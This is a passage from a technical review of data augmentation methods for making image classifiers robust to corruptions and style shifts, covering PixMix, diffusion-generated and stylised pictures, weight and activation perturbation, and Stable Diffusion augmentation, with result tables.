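For example, the lighthouse row (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2) could be mixed with a fractal row (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.4). Adding them with weights of 0.7 and 0.5 gives (0.59, 0.61, 0.86, 0.34), which almost erases the tower's left edge. Multiplying them with the same two numbers as exponents gives about (0.31, 0.27, 0.66, 0.21). The weights don't have to add up to 1, so the picture can become brighter or darker overall. Each round has an even chance of using the photograph itself, so about 39% of the copies contain no fractal or visualisation.

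Hendrycks and colleagues continued training a pretrained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with each method:

| Training | Error, ordinary photographs | mCE | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Error, renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 78.2 | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| AugMix, without its extra loss | 22.8% | 71.0 | 56.5% | 61.7% |
| Style transfer | 25.4% | 70.9 | 57.6% | 58.5% |
| PixMix | 22.6% | 65.8 | 44.3% | 60.1% |

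PixMix lowers the error on renditions by 3.7 points, less than style transfer does. DeepAugment lowered it by 6.1 points in its original experiments, where the ordinary network had nearly the same error, and also reached a better mCE, 60.4. More structured distortions therefore don't reduce the error on renditions further.

PixMix's result is much more impressive on ImageNet-C-bar, where it lowers the error by 16.7 points. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered it by 9.4 in tests by Mintun and colleagues. But several corruptions in that set lay regular or cloud-like patterns over the photograph, such as concentric waves and plasma noise. The fractals and feature visualisations that PixMix mixes in may look more like these patterns than DeepAugment's smears do, so resemblance could explain much of the gain. Measuring the distance from PixMix's copies to each of the ten corruptions would test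 this.

Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of augmentations that resemble the test corruptions. They leave EDSR and Noise2Net out of their main comparison and class them as noise-based methods, which they say sometimes nearly overlap with the test. A year earlier, a paper with the same first author had described DeepAugment's augmentations as disjoint from the test corruptions.

On CIFAR-100, average error on corrupted pictures was 50.0% with ordinary training and 30.5% with PixMix. Replacing PixMix's fractals and visualisations with computer-drawn squares of random size and colour gave an error of 36.2%, which still achieves about 70% of the improvement. Real photographs from the web gave 34.5%, so the fractals and visualisations were more useful here than real pictures, although PixMix used the photographs only as overlays and not as labelled examples.

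PixMix also improved the detection of unfamiliar pictures, raising AUROC on ImageNet from 79.7% to 85.7%, though some of those pictures were pure noise or simple blobs. DeepAugment made detection slightly worse on average in tests by Krumpl and colleagues. Some of the fractals PixMix uses are under copyright, which is a legal problem for commercial users. *MoireDB* (2025) proposes replacing them with interference patterns generated from a formula.

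### Stylised pictures from a generator

Siedel and colleagues add new pictures of the objects as well as new textures. They use a million pictures from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, which can then generate new ones from pure noise. In each epoch, generated pictures replace about half of the real ones, so the number of training pictures stays the same. They then apply the style of a random painting to some of the real and generated pictures. Finally, TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen simple operation at a random strength.

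Stylising generated pictures should help because they often have convincing shapes but slightly wrong textures, and stylising keeps the shape while replacing the texture with a painted one. The standard measure of quality compares the activations of generated and real pictures. On this measure, stylising makes generated CIFAR-100 pictures more than ten times worse. Training on the stylised pictures still works better, so the measure is a poor guide to which pictures help a classifier.

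On TinyImageNet-C, the full method reaches an accuracy of 49.3%, compared with 39.6% for TrivialAugment alone and 36.3% for AugMix with DeepAugment. Siedel and colleagues also tested every combination of the three parts. The figures for corrupted pictures cover a slightly wider set of corruptions, so the last one is a little lower than 49.3%:

| Training on TinyImageNet | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, corrupted pictures |
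|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 24.6% |
| TrivialAugment | 68.0% | 39.4% |
| Style transfer | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| Generated pictures | 73.4% | 33.7% |
| TrivialAugment and style transfer | 68.1% | 44.4% |
| TrivialAugment and generated pictures | 73.7% | 45.6% |
| Style transfer and generated pictures | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| All three | 73.1% | 48.0% |

TrivialAugment, by far the simplest part, applies random operations from a set that people chose, and by itself it achieves 63% of the total gain on corrupted images. Generated images and style transfer go further, together adding another 8.6 points.

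Some of the benefit of the generated pictures may come from extra real data. The diffusion model for TinyImageNet was trained on small versions of the photographs in ImageNet, a much larger collection, so its pictures can carry information from photographs that the classifier was not trained on. Generated pictures raised clean accuracy by 11.4 points on TinyImageNet but by only 2.8 on CIFAR-100, which is consistent with this explanation.

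The gains also extend to unfamiliar corruptions. On the TinyImageNet version of the second set of corruptions, by Mintun and colleagues, the full method scores 44.7%, compared with 31.0% for ordinary training. It keeps 56% of its gain on the first set, while TrivialAugment keeps 43% and AugMix with DeepAugment keeps 60%. AugMix with DeepAugment is therefore slightly better than TrivialAugment on the second set, although it is worse on the first.

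DeepAugment did no harm on small images in these tests. With enlarged CIFAR-10 images, adding DeepAugment to AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images from 86.6% to 88.7%. This supports the idea that DeepAugment failed in Yoo and Yoon's tests because of how they made or used the copies.

Siedel and colleagues chose the method's settings partly by accuracy on corrupted validation images, which may favour it over methods with fixed settings. Style transfer makes each epoch on TinyImageNet take 2.6 times as long. They did not test the method on renditions, where painted textures might help.

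Style transfer can also repaint only part of a picture. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Texture-Aware Strategies for Subregion Style Transfer Augmentation*, repaint one random patch and one patch with a lot of fine detail. With ResNet-50, this raised accuracy on STL-10, a small set of photographs, from 79.2% with random patches alone to 81.7%. The test used ordinary photographs, so it provides no evidence about distribution shift.

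### Disturbing the classifier instead of the picture

If the benefit of augmentation comes from making a classifier tolerate disturbance in general, it may not need altered pictures at all. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024), propose DAMP, which multiplies each of the classifier's weights by a random number close to 1 during training. Like Yoo and Yoon, they match a change in the picture with a change in the weights. For an input x that changes by ε, and the weight w that multiplies it:

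w · (x + ε) = w · (1 + ε/x) · x

This doesn't mean that DAMP imitates any particular corruption. The matching change in w depends on x, so it differs from pixel to pixel, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere. Trinh and colleagues also have to assume that tolerance of simulated disturbances carries over to real corruptions. This assumption is close to what the variety view is meant to explain, so their theory can't independently support that view.

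Training with DAMP takes about as long as ordinary training, but its effect on ResNet-50 is modest. Compared with dropout, it lowers the average error from about 62% to 59% on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. In tests by Mintun and colleagues, DeepAugment lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 11.5 points. DAMP also lowers the error by 6.3 points on photographs that a program turned into drawings, but by only 2.0 points on ImageNet-Sketch, and it makes almost no difference on ImageNet-D.

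DAMP helps a small vision transformer much more. After 200 epochs with only basic cropping and mirroring, the transformer's error on sketches was 88.0% with dropout and 81.8% with DAMP. DAMP also lowered its error on ordinary photographs by 5 points, so part of the gain is better accuracy in general. When training used RandAugment and Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs and their labels, the error on sketches was 71.0% with dropout and 68.0% with DAMP. Those networks trained for longer, but altering the pictures still appears to matter more than perturbing the weights.

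*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) instead perturbs the classifier's activations and uses a search to choose the perturbation. At one inner layer, the method adds the same change δ to the activations of all images of a class. For tests on new styles or places, it chooses δ by taking three small steps in the direction that raises the loss. The method is similar to AdversarialAugment, except that it never turns the perturbed activations back into an image.

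The method raised accuracy from 85.5% to 87.8% on PACS and from 66.5% to 69.5% on OfficeHome, the two mixed collections on which DeepAugment did badly in Yoo and Yoon's tests. It also gained 2.8 points on TerraIncognita, a collection of wild animal photographs taken by automatic cameras in different places. This is one of the few gains when the location changes. However, a rival method that averages the network's weights during training came within 0.8 points of it on every collection, and Li does not report the spread across the three runs. Training on CIFAR-100 took about 18% longer with the method.

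Methods of this kind can be combined with image augmentation. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) describes a method that randomly resets some of a network's weights to reference values during fine-tuning. Better image augmentation improved the method's results by another 0.6 points when the training images were sketches.

### Generators that have learned from art

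Siedel and colleagues used diffusion models trained only on collections of ordinary photographs. Stable Diffusion was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and can draw a lighthouse as clip art or as an oil painting. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of using it to make training pictures.

Most of these methods start from a real photograph x and add random noise ε:

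x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

At a = 0.25, the program scales the photograph by 0.5 and adds noise with a weight of 0.87. Stable Diffusion then removes the noise while following a text description. The more noise the program adds, the less the result has to look like the original. DeepAugment can only distort what is in a photograph, but this process can replace the photograph's content with something the generator learned from other images.

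In the test closest to ImageNet-R, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 ordinary photographs for each of the 345 classes in DomainNet. They adapted the descriptions to each style, as in "a sketch image of a lighthouse". The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training and three of the methods. GIF uses elaborate descriptions and adjusts the noise to make the results more varied. DiffuseMix follows written instructions to edit a photograph's style. Diff-Mix turns the object in a photograph into an object of another class and keeps the background.

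| Training | Photographs | Clip art | Paintings | Sketches | Rough doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| DiffuseMix | 32.4% | 10.5% | 10.7% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GIF | 46.8% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 18.5% | 5.1% |
| Diff-Mix | 49.7% | 31.6% | 24.7% | 24.9% | 5.0% |

Diff-Mix doubles accuracy on photographs and raises accuracy on sketches elevenfold. The ordinary classifier is only 9% as accurate on sketches as on photographs, while the one trained with Diff-Mix is 50% as accurate. A general improvement from having more training pictures therefore probably doesn't explain all of the gain on sketches.

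Li and colleagues describe the pictures in the test styles as completely unseen during training. That is true of DomainNet's own sketches, but a classifier trained on generated sketches has already seen the style. Stable Diffusion can draw sketches because it learned from similar pictures, so those pictures influence the classifier indirectly. The gain is useful for recognising sketches, but it is weak evidence that the classifier would handle a style the generator was not prompted to draw.

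A simple control would use the same generator with descriptions of photographs only. If accuracy on sketches still rose nearly as much, varied photographs would be enough to produce most of the gain, but if most of the gain disappeared, it must have come from the generated sketches. The result might also differ with a large training set, since 20 photographs per class leave much more room for improvement than ImageNet's 1,300 or so.

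Rough doodles remain difficult even with generated pictures, probably because Stable Diffusion rarely produces such simple line drawings. CLIP also failed on doodles in the tests by Kempf and colleagues.

Generated images can also have the wrong labels. On a collection of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, all four methods that Li and colleagues tried lowered accuracy, from 41.9% with ordinary training to between 32.9% and 39.0%. Related species can differ in small details that the generator had not learned, so a generated image could look plausible but show the wrong species. When the classifier only had to name the broader biological order, the best method raised accuracy by half a percentage point.
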